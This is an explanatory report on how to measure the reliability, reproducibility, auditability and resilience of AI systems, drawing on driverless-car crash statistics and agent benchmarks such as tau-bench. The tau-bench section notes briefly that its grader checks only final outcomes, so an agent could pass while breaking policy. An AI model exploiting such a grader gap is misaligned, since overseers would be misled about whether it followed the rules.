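# Reliability, reproducibility, auditability and resilience of AI systems at scale

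## What the four properties mean and why a demonstration cannot show them

Reliability describes how often a system fails, reproducibility whether anyone can get the same results again, auditability whether people can later establish what the system did, and resilience how well it handles adverse conditions. Engineers, laboratory scientists and accountants developed these terms separately, before today's AI, and the people who now build, buy and regulate AI systems do not always use them the same way.

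People often first learn about an AI system from a live or recorded demonstration in which it completes a task. A demonstration is good evidence that the system can do the task under some conditions, but it does not provide enough information to decide whether a shop or a hospital should depend on the system.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines an AI system as any engineered system whose outputs (text, forecasts, recommendations, decisions) serve objectives people have set. At the core of most current systems is a *model*, a mathematical function whose numerical parameters come from training on data. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce an output, although ISO/IEC reserves the word for its older sense, reasoning from premises to a conclusion. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in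 several steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. The standard's definition is much wider and arguably includes thermostats.

An imaginary agent that handles refunds for an online shop will serve as an example. It reads a customer's email, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes money and, if so, sends the payment.

### The vocabulary of dependability

Much of the engineering vocabulary goes back to a terminology committee that two societies of computer engineers set up in 1980. The committee's best-known product, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), gives definitions meant to cover everything from a logic gate to a network with human operators. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from what is correct. An *error* is the part of the system's internal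 state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. If the refund agent works from a currency table with a wrong entry for Danish kroner, the entry is a fault. It can lie dormant for months, and a demonstration with a French order would not reveal it. When a Danish order arrives, the agent computes a wrong amount, which is an error, and when it pays out that amount, there is a failure.

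A system can also fail while meeting its specification, because the specification described the job badly. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too.

They treat *dependability* as the general concept, with five attributes: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Of the four properties discussed here, only reliability is on that list. Much of what people now call resilience appears under other names, such as fault tolerance, service restoration and "degraded mode", in which a damaged system still offers part of its service. The closest match to auditability is accountability, a secondary attribute that concerns whether the identity of the person who performed an operation is available and intact.

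### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job, without unacceptable side effects, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Someone must define each of these terms for a given system before a reliability figure means anything. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) states that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

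If a vendor calls the refund agent 99% reliable, the meaning of that figure depends on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure if the agent paid the right amount but quoted another customer's address in its reply. They would also count policy violations and unauthorised actions. They would count it as a success when the agent notices that it lacks information and hands the case to a person. More contentiously, they treat a right answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure of reasoning. A shop that cares only about the amount might disagree, though the same reasoning could produce a wrong amount on a different order.

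The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and environment for which the claim is made. If an agent has been tested only on polite English emails, its failure rate on angry Portuguese ones is unknown. The evidence consists of tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Pan and colleagues say it is valid only while conditions stay materially the same, so a new prompt, tool or model version calls for new tests of whatever it affects.

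Definitions of reliability vary. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) gives two. One, from electrical engineering, is close to the definition above and also specifies a time interval and given conditions. The other, from information security, requires only "consistent intended behaviour and results". The US standards agency NIST adopted the engineering definition in its AI risk framework, which is excerpted in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) and is now under revision. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies classical measures, such as the mean time between failures, to status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Such data can show whether a service was up, which is only part of its intended job.

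*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" in the broadest sense, dividing it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It argues that an average success rate hides differences that matter to users. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has the same average as one that fails on a random tenth, but people can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. The paper leaves safety out of its overall score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs. These are good reasons to measure more than one thing, but calling all of it reliability makes it hard to ask whether a system has one of the properties and lacks another, so this report uses the narrower sense.

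### Reproducibility

Reproducibility is the degree to which the same inputs and setup give the same result. "The same result" can mean at least three things. Results match *bit for bit* if the outputs are identical. They match *in distribution* if individual outputs differ but occur with the same frequencies over many runs. They match *in conclusion* if they support the same finding, for instance that one model is better than another at approving refunds.

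The idea of reproducibility comes from science, where a result carries little weight until other people can get it too. A chemist who repeats a measurement usually needs to reach the same conclusion, not match the last decimal. But an engineer who has to find out why the agent paid one customer twice needs to recreate that exact run. Avižienis and colleagues apply the term to faults, calling a fault *solid* if engineers can trigger it at will and *elusive* if they cannot. Most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

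Rabanser and colleagues measure agreement between repeated runs of a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Reproducibility therefore does not guarantee correctness.

There is also no agreement on how to classify reproducibility. Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency between runs as part of reliability, work on AI auditing describes reproducibility as one of the things that make audits easier, and ISO/IEC does not include it among its examples of trustworthiness characteristics.

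### Auditability

Auditability is the degree to which authorised people can later reconstruct and check what a system did, from records they can obtain and trust. The records must exist, the people who need them must be able to get them, and there must be a way to tell whether anyone has altered them. A *log*, an automatic and time-stamped record of what a system received and did, meets only the first requirement. A tamper-evident log, in which later changes are detectable, also helps with the third. Access depends on contracts, law and goodwill as much as on engineering.

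The term comes from financial audit, in which an accountant checks a company's books against independent evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Companies arrange their work so that it leaves records, because otherwise the auditor would have nothing to check. Likewise, if nobody switched on the refund agent's logging before the disputed payment, even an expert cannot recover the record afterwards.

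Verma and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards over a system's whole life, including its training data and its management. They also separate auditability from transparency (the availability of information about a system) and from explainability (making its workings understandable to people). The separation is useful because a log may show that the agent looked up an order at 14:02 and paid €400 at 14:03, even if nobody can explain why the model judged the claim valid. The log also allows *replay*, stepping through the recorded run again, even if the agent would never produce that run a second time.

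Auditability also depends on who does the checking. A company's own audit team may see everything, but Verma and colleagues note that its findings rarely reach outsiders, who do not regard such audits as independent. A company can therefore have a system it is able to audit but that the customer who lost €400 cannot.

### Resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep an acceptable level of service during a disturbance and to recover afterwards. The fullest treatment is a draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), whose final version is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026). The draft defines a term for each stage. A system *absorbs* a stress if it withstands the stress without unacceptable loss of capability. It *degrades gracefully* if damage leaves it in a state that is still acceptable. It *recovers* if it regains what it lost, in part, in full or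 with some improvement.

Suppose the shop's order database goes down. The refund agent absorbs a ten-second outage by trying again. In a two-hour outage, it degrades by stopping payments, telling customers that a person will reply, and putting their emails in a queue. When the database returns, the agent recovers by working through the queue without paying anyone twice. The draft allows for a lower standard of acceptable service during the outage than on a normal day.

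According to ISO/IEC, resilience once meant mainly recovering from disturbances, then came to include withstanding them, and most recently avoiding them altogether. The last addition makes resilience hard to test, because a system that has avoided every disturbance has given no evidence of how it would behave in one, so the definition used here leaves it out. Within a few lines, NIST uses the word both for withstanding unexpected events and for returning to normal function after them. A software quality standard that the draft cites puts recoverability under reliability.

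Robustness is a narrower idea. It describes how little performance changes when inputs or surroundings change, and does not cover recovery. An agent that treats "I want a refund" and "money back please" alike is robust to rewording. ISO/IEC treats robustness as one means to resilience, but a system can have either without the other. A service that runs evenly through every ordinary variation may still collapse under an unusual one and stay down for a week, while one that fails under slight provocation may be back in two seconds. Rabanser and colleagues test what they describe as resilience to faults by injecting timeouts and tool errors, then dividing the agent's success rate under those faults by its normal rate, capped at 1. They class this as robustness, which fits because the ratio does not measure how long recovery takes or what state the database is left in.

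AI policy documents also use the term *societal resilience* to mean that institutions and infrastructure are prepared for AI failures and misuse that were not prevented. It is a property of the system's surroundings, and it can make up for a lack of resilience in the system itself. For example, a shop can keep operating when a fragile AI agent fails if its staff can still process refunds by hand.

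### Why one run is not enough

Watching a single run from start to finish does not establish whether a system has any of the four properties. Reliability describes how the system performs over many runs, most of which have not happened yet. Reproducibility is about how runs compare, so assessing it requires at least two. Auditability depends on what information remains after a run and who can access it. Resilience is visible only when something disrupts the system, and most demonstrations are designed to go smoothly.

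One successful run, chosen by someone who wants to impress, cannot establish any of the four properties, but all four can be tested. The bias of a coin is non-observable in the same sense, yet a few hundred tosses will reveal it quite well. Repeated trials can bound a failure rate, and reruns can test reproducibility. An outsider can test auditability by asking for the log and trying to use it, and engineers can test resilience by unplugging the database. A demonstration can still provide some evidence. If the presenter unplugs the database on stage, the audience sees how the system handles that disturbance once, and a single wrong payment proves that the failure rate is above zero.

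A short run of successes establishes little about reliability. Suppose that runs are independent, conditions are constant, and the true failure rate is q. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten successes in ten tries, this is about 26%. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce ten clean runs less than 5% of the time, but an agent that fails with one customer in five would produce them about 11% of the time. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

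| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Real studies run into the same limit. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) presents a method for translating plain English into a formal language for describing engineered systems. All 604 cases ended without a conformance error. The paper calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, which matches 3/604, and limits its claim to cases like those sampled.

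That restriction matters because the same clean record can support very different conclusions under different operating conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests for dangerous abilities, where completing the task is the unwanted event. In its example, an agent tries each of four steps ten times and never succeeds. With 97.5% confidence, the chance that the agent completes the whole task stays at or below 1% for at least 169 further attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the test's prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

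Reliability falls as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent could fail on only about one step in 10,000. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which helps, and their steps are seldom independent, which can help or hurt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example in which a hidden condition, present with probability r, decides the outcome of every attempt, so two steps in a row succeed with probability r instead of r². This kind of dependence makes a chain of steps more likely to succeed but makes a backup less useful. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of wrong refunds would both miss one in 10,000, but if both run on the same model they may miss the same ones, and the figure can rise to one in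 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, an example of what engineers call common-cause failure.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 would almost certainly stay hidden in a hundred test runs, but at ten million requests a day it means 1,000 failures a day. The count also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 90 safety prompts, with 9,000 outputs per model, under three increasingly broad definitions of failure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of outputs. Google's Gemma almost never did, but it failed to refuse in 14.14%, so a definition that leaves out gibberish favours GPT-OSS.

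Standard tests are far too small to detect such rates directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations as using hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. It also shows that testers who can record more than pass or fail can improve on the 3/n bound. Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how probable a bad output was for each query, even where none had appeared, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 10,000 failures a day when 1,000 were predicted.

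All of this assumes that nobody selected the runs, but a demonstration usually shows a selected run. If the makers of the agent that completes its 100 steps 37% of the time record five attempts, the chance that at least one is flawless is 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90%. With 22 attempts, even an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of producing a flawless recording. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the probability of success in all k attempts pass^k. The selected recording reflects pass@k, while a customer who needs the job done every time depends on pass^k.

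Selection also weakens what a viewer can infer from a demonstration. Suppose the question is whether an agent succeeds 37% or 99% of the time. A single unselected success favours the higher rate by about 2.7 to 1. If the makers recorded five takes and showed the best, a success favours it by only 1.1 to 1. Even honest presenters naturally choose a task that suits the system, wording that worked last time and a day when the network is up, and each choice narrows the conditions that the success represents. A viewer who knows the number of takes can correct for it, but correcting for the other choices is harder.

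### From the four properties to trust

Avižienis and colleagues originally defined dependability as the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted", and trust as "accepted dependence". The acceptance may be deliberate, unthinking or unwilling. By this definition, a shop that makes no provision for the agent's failures trusts the agent to that extent, whatever its managers believe. ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations "in a verifiable way", which adds a demand for proof. These definitions can be used to argue that the four properties decide whether a system can be trusted.

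1. Trust in a system is justified only if there are grounds to expect that its failures will be no more frequent and no more severe than the people who depend on it can accept.
2. Such grounds require a failure rate for the system's actual job under its actual conditions (reliability).
3. A measured rate is informative only if the system in use behaves like the system in the test, at least in distribution (reproducibility).
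4. Some failures will happen anyway, and unless people can reconstruct them, they cannot count, correct or compensate them properly (auditability).
5. Conditions will sooner or later go wrong, and the harm then depends on how service degrades and returns (resilience).
6. Once these four matters are settled, nothing else of comparable weight remains.

Premises 2 to 5 each depend on a practical assumption that real cases can test. Premise 2 requires that someone can collect enough runs to bound the relevant rate. Premise 3 requires that the system being measured stays the same, though a supplier may change the model or the components around it. Premise 4 is of little use if whoever holds the records won't release them. Premise 5 requires tests whose disturbances resemble the ones that eventually occur.

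Premise 6 is the most doubtful. NIST treats being "valid and reliable" as necessary for trustworthiness, but it lists further characteristics, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate attacks and the system's values from their account of reliability. A refund agent built to turn away customers with foreign names could do so reliably and reproducibly, keep complete logs, and continue working through any power cut. It would count as reliable because reliability is judged against the *intended* job, and the customer's intentions may not be the ones that define that job.

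## How many miles driverless cars need to establish a failure rate

Driverless cars offer unusually good conditions for measuring a failure rate. A death or an injury is a clear failure, the distance driven measures use, and public records show how often human drivers fail over the same distance. But fatal failures are rare. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse than human drivers.

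### The minimum: 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial, so the distance follows from the 3/n bound, solved for the number of miles, n. In its exact form, with C as the confidence level and F as the chance of a fatal failure in a mile:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

With C at 95% and F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, the formula gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Americans together drive that distance in under an hour. When the study appeared, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

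The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The test would also fail many good cars, since a fleet with one fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock assume that the cars' true rate, λ, is 20% below the human rate, H, and require an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence:

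n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring the cars safer when they are not, and the 0.842 limits the chance of missing a real improvement. For deaths, the formula gives 11 billion miles. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements take far more miles to confirm, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they require far fewer miles.

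| What the cars must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they were calculated by assuming that the rate for human drivers is fixed and exactly known. The human fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

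### The older limit on testing for rare failures

Two papers from 1993 had already made the general argument about software. One, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered life-critical systems such as aircraft controls, where a common target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. They argued that no statistical method gets around this problem. Engineers can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix faults, but this still requires far too much testing. Running several separately written versions of the program helps only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible test can confirm that at such low failure rates.

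Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, and who initially thought every failure rate equally plausible. For this observer, the program has a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. A long failure-free record therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the record itself.

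A failure rate is easier to establish for driverless cars than for aircraft. Human driving results in about 270 deaths per billion hours, assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour, and a fleet of similar driverless cars accumulates hours in parallel.

### What Waymo's mileage can resolve

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now has the longest public record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). Waymo's own analysis compares its cars with average human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault.

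Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals below are calculated with Waymo's exact Poisson method from the crash counts implied by its percentages, treating the human crash rate as known.

| Worst outcome in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
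| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. The evidence for individual cities can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none.

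As the mileage has grown, the record has supported conclusions about more kinds of outcomes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles, too few for conclusions about fatal crashes. By 56.7 million miles, Waymo could report a statistically significant reduction in serious injuries.

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its total is close to the 275-million-mile threshold, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths. Figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, allow a rough check. On surface streets in four of Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in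 about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes, so it is not directly comparable with Kalra and Paddock's count of deaths. At that rate, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the record would already favour Waymo. If all three were, a fleet no safer than average drivers would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The count of three also leaves out any crash for which Waymo had not obtained the police report.

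### Disputes over the comparison

The comparison between driverless cars and human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. It also raises the rate by roughly half to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Instead of adjusting the human rate for unreported crashes, they read the companies' descriptions of driverless-car crashes and keep only those that a reasonable person would have reported.

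Waymo's rate is lower by either method, though how much lower is much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below the human one (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with non-fatal injuries were 81% less frequent. A deliberately unfair comparison sets Waymo's own injury count, which includes injuries too slight for most people to report, against the lower human rates. Even then, Waymo's rate is between 47% and 63% lower in each of the four cities that both analyses cover.

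Some critics think the average driver is the wrong standard. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the average includes bad and drunk drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what difference they make on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a stricter standard. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers, a comparison that accounts for the age of the vehicle but not for whether the driver was sober or attentive.

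The record also covers a narrow range of operating conditions. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo excludes freeways from the human figures too, which makes the comparison fairer but provides no evidence about freeways. Its adjustment for location cannot account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The IIHS president described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

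Another complication is that robotaxis often travel empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo makes the strong counterargument that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes.

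Independent analyses of driverless crashes can still depend on company data. Waymo publishes its crash lists and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations, federal rules require it to report crashes, and journals have reviewed its methods. The IIHS study judged independently which crashes to count, but it took the mileage from Waymo and relied on crash descriptions written by the companies, some heavily redacted. Jang found that such descriptions can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but a language model using the companies' descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7.

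### Why a count of failures is not a rate

Other companies' records are harder to use because they do not publish full mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, a former competitor, and 89 for Waymo, including those with a safety driver. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell which company crashed more often per mile. Voluntary publication also creates a selection problem, since a company with a poor record has less reason to publish.

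Pan and colleagues show how much an assessment of reliability can depend on exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could occur. They analysed 479 disengagements on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. These were cases in which a test car left autonomous mode, and most were not crashes.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
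| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove much further. The mileage used to calculate a rate also has to cover the same driving as the failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California, and warns that the resulting rate should be interpreted with caution.

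The same data show that failures cluster. The simplest model, a Poisson process, assumes that failures are independent, so the variance of the monthly counts should equal their mean after adjusting for mileage. Waymo's variance was about twice the mean, so 224 clustered events carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. Bad months might reflect a change in routes or in the cars in the fleet, but the data do not identify the cause.

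Allowing for clustering can change a conclusion. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, and the decline was close to statistical significance under the Poisson assumption. After Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to account for clustering, the result was compatible with no change. Cruise's decline of 7% a month and Pony AI's of 14% remained statistically significant after the correction.

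Kalra and Paddock's calculation and Waymo's confidence intervals both assume that crashes are independent. This assumption matters little for injury crashes, because doubling the variance would widen Waymo's interval only to about 78% to 86%. A fault shared by every car is a larger concern, because an unusual event can then affect much of the fleet at once, as the San Francisco blackout did to Waymo's in December 2025.

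### Whether the evidence survives a software update

Waymo's total of 271 million miles combines miles driven by many versions of its software, so the published rate is an average over versions that may have failed at different rates.

Pan and colleagues hold the stricter view that much of this evidence no longer applies after an update. A small change can introduce a new fault, and the old record contains no information about it.

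Waymo argues that combining releases is normal practice, as in studies of automatic emergency braking that pool systems from several manufacturers. Splitting the mileage by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and most of the miles are recent anyway. Waymo also tests every release before using it, and regards the road record as a check on that approval process. If many successive releases have driven safely, there is some reason to expect the same of the next one. The 68% reduction found by Teoh and colleagues lends this some support, since it is similar to the 64% that an earlier study found for Google's cars in 2017.

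The argument is weaker for a new sensor system or a move onto freeways than for routine updates, because the approval process has less of a record with such large changes. How quickly monitoring would reveal a bad update depends on the severity of the failures it causes. Quartz (2026) gives Waymo's total as just over 220 million miles in March, which implies about 50 million more by the end of June. At that pace, Waymo would expect around 34 injury crashes a quarter and would soon notice an update that doubled that number. Serious crashes occur only about once every five months, so Waymo might need years to be sure that an update had doubled their rate. A rise to the human rate would mean about ten serious crashes a quarter, which would be obvious within months.

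### Evidence besides mileage

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to supplement road testing with other methods, including simulation and staged scenarios. On a test track, engineers can create a dangerous situation as often as they like. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every million miles. If a car passes 300 staged versions without a collision, its failure rate in that situation is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the situation would cause no more than about one collision per 100 million miles. Encountering it 300 times on the road would take 300 million miles.

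To get an overall failure rate, engineers must multiply how often each situation occurs by the chance of failure in it, then add up the results. The total omits any situation they didn't list, and it is wrong if a dummy on a test track behaves differently from a child. Standards such as ISO 34502, cited in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), provide a framework for scenario testing but cannot guarantee that the list is complete.

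Simulation allows many more trials and can recreate events too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results suggest that the software avoids many errors that kill people now. They cannot reveal errors that only a machine would make, because every case came from a crash involving human drivers. Engineers can look for such errors by deliberately introducing faults in simulation. Pan and colleagues describe a study that injected errors into a simulated car's systems for detecting objects and estimating its position. An error in one system made errors in others more likely, so a model that treated them as independent fitted the results poorly.

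A *safety case* brings these kinds of evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To support its main claim, that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, Waymo divides possible hazards into categories, sets a standard for each, and gives evidence that the software meets it. The format helps a reviewer find a weak step, such as relying on a simulator that nobody has checked against real crashes. But the developer writes the argument, and an outsider who cannot examine the evidence must take much of it on trust.

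The safety case also affects how much a clean driving record can add. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's miles, although no developer would put a car on the road without grounds for confidence in it. Suppose that a car has either the death rate of human drivers or one tenth of it, and that prior evidence makes the higher rate only 10% likely. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 4%. If the prior evidence had made both rates equally likely, the same miles would reduce that probability only to 27%.

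Developers therefore tend to expand in stages, using safe driving at each stage to justify the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it unavoidable. Because the confidence at any stage may be mistaken, they also propose a way to limit the risk to the public while evidence accumulates.

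## How often AI agents succeed when given the same task repeatedly

Repeating a test is much cheaper for an AI agent than for a car. Testers can reset the agent's database, resend the same request and see whether the agent succeeds again. Most published scores are still based on a single attempt at each task. They come from *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and usually give the share of tasks that an agent completed.

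### A customer-service test with repeated runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Much like the imaginary refund agent, the agent in this benchmark deals with customers of a made-up shop (115 tasks) or airline (50 tasks), following a written policy and using tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions.

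Each task has only one correct outcome under the policy. A program checks whether the final database matches that outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. It doesn't check the steps the agent took, so an agent could pass even if it broke the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and average this fraction over all tasks:

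pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, and pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because random error in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

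The older measure, pass@k, needs only one success, and its estimate for each task is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). In the same example, no pair of runs contains two failures, so pass@2 is 100%. Researchers developed pass@k for computer code, where automated tests can pick out a version that works.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 experiments, completed 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on the same tasks. GPT-4o therefore succeeded reliably on some tasks and only occasionally on others. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, which phrased the request differently each time, while GPT-4o itself ran at its least random setting.

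The results also depended on how ordinary the rules were. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks, where common sense is usually enough. On the airline tasks it fell from 33% to 11%, because rules such as the baggage allowance for each class of member are hard to guess. Results for a shop with unusual refund rules would probably be closer to the airline's.

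### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 (at least one succeeds) | 80% | 99.97% |

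An agent that averages 80% across tasks must have a pass^5 between 33% and 80%. If its chance of success on a task is p, its chance of succeeding in all five attempts is p⁵, which is never more than p. The average of p⁵ therefore cannot exceed 80%. It is lowest, at 33%, when p is 80% on every task.

Real agents tend to fall in the middle. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

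The steady agent suits the shop better, provided that staff can recognise the tasks it cannot do, such as handling orders paid for partly with a gift card. The erratic agent may fail on any kind of order, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers.

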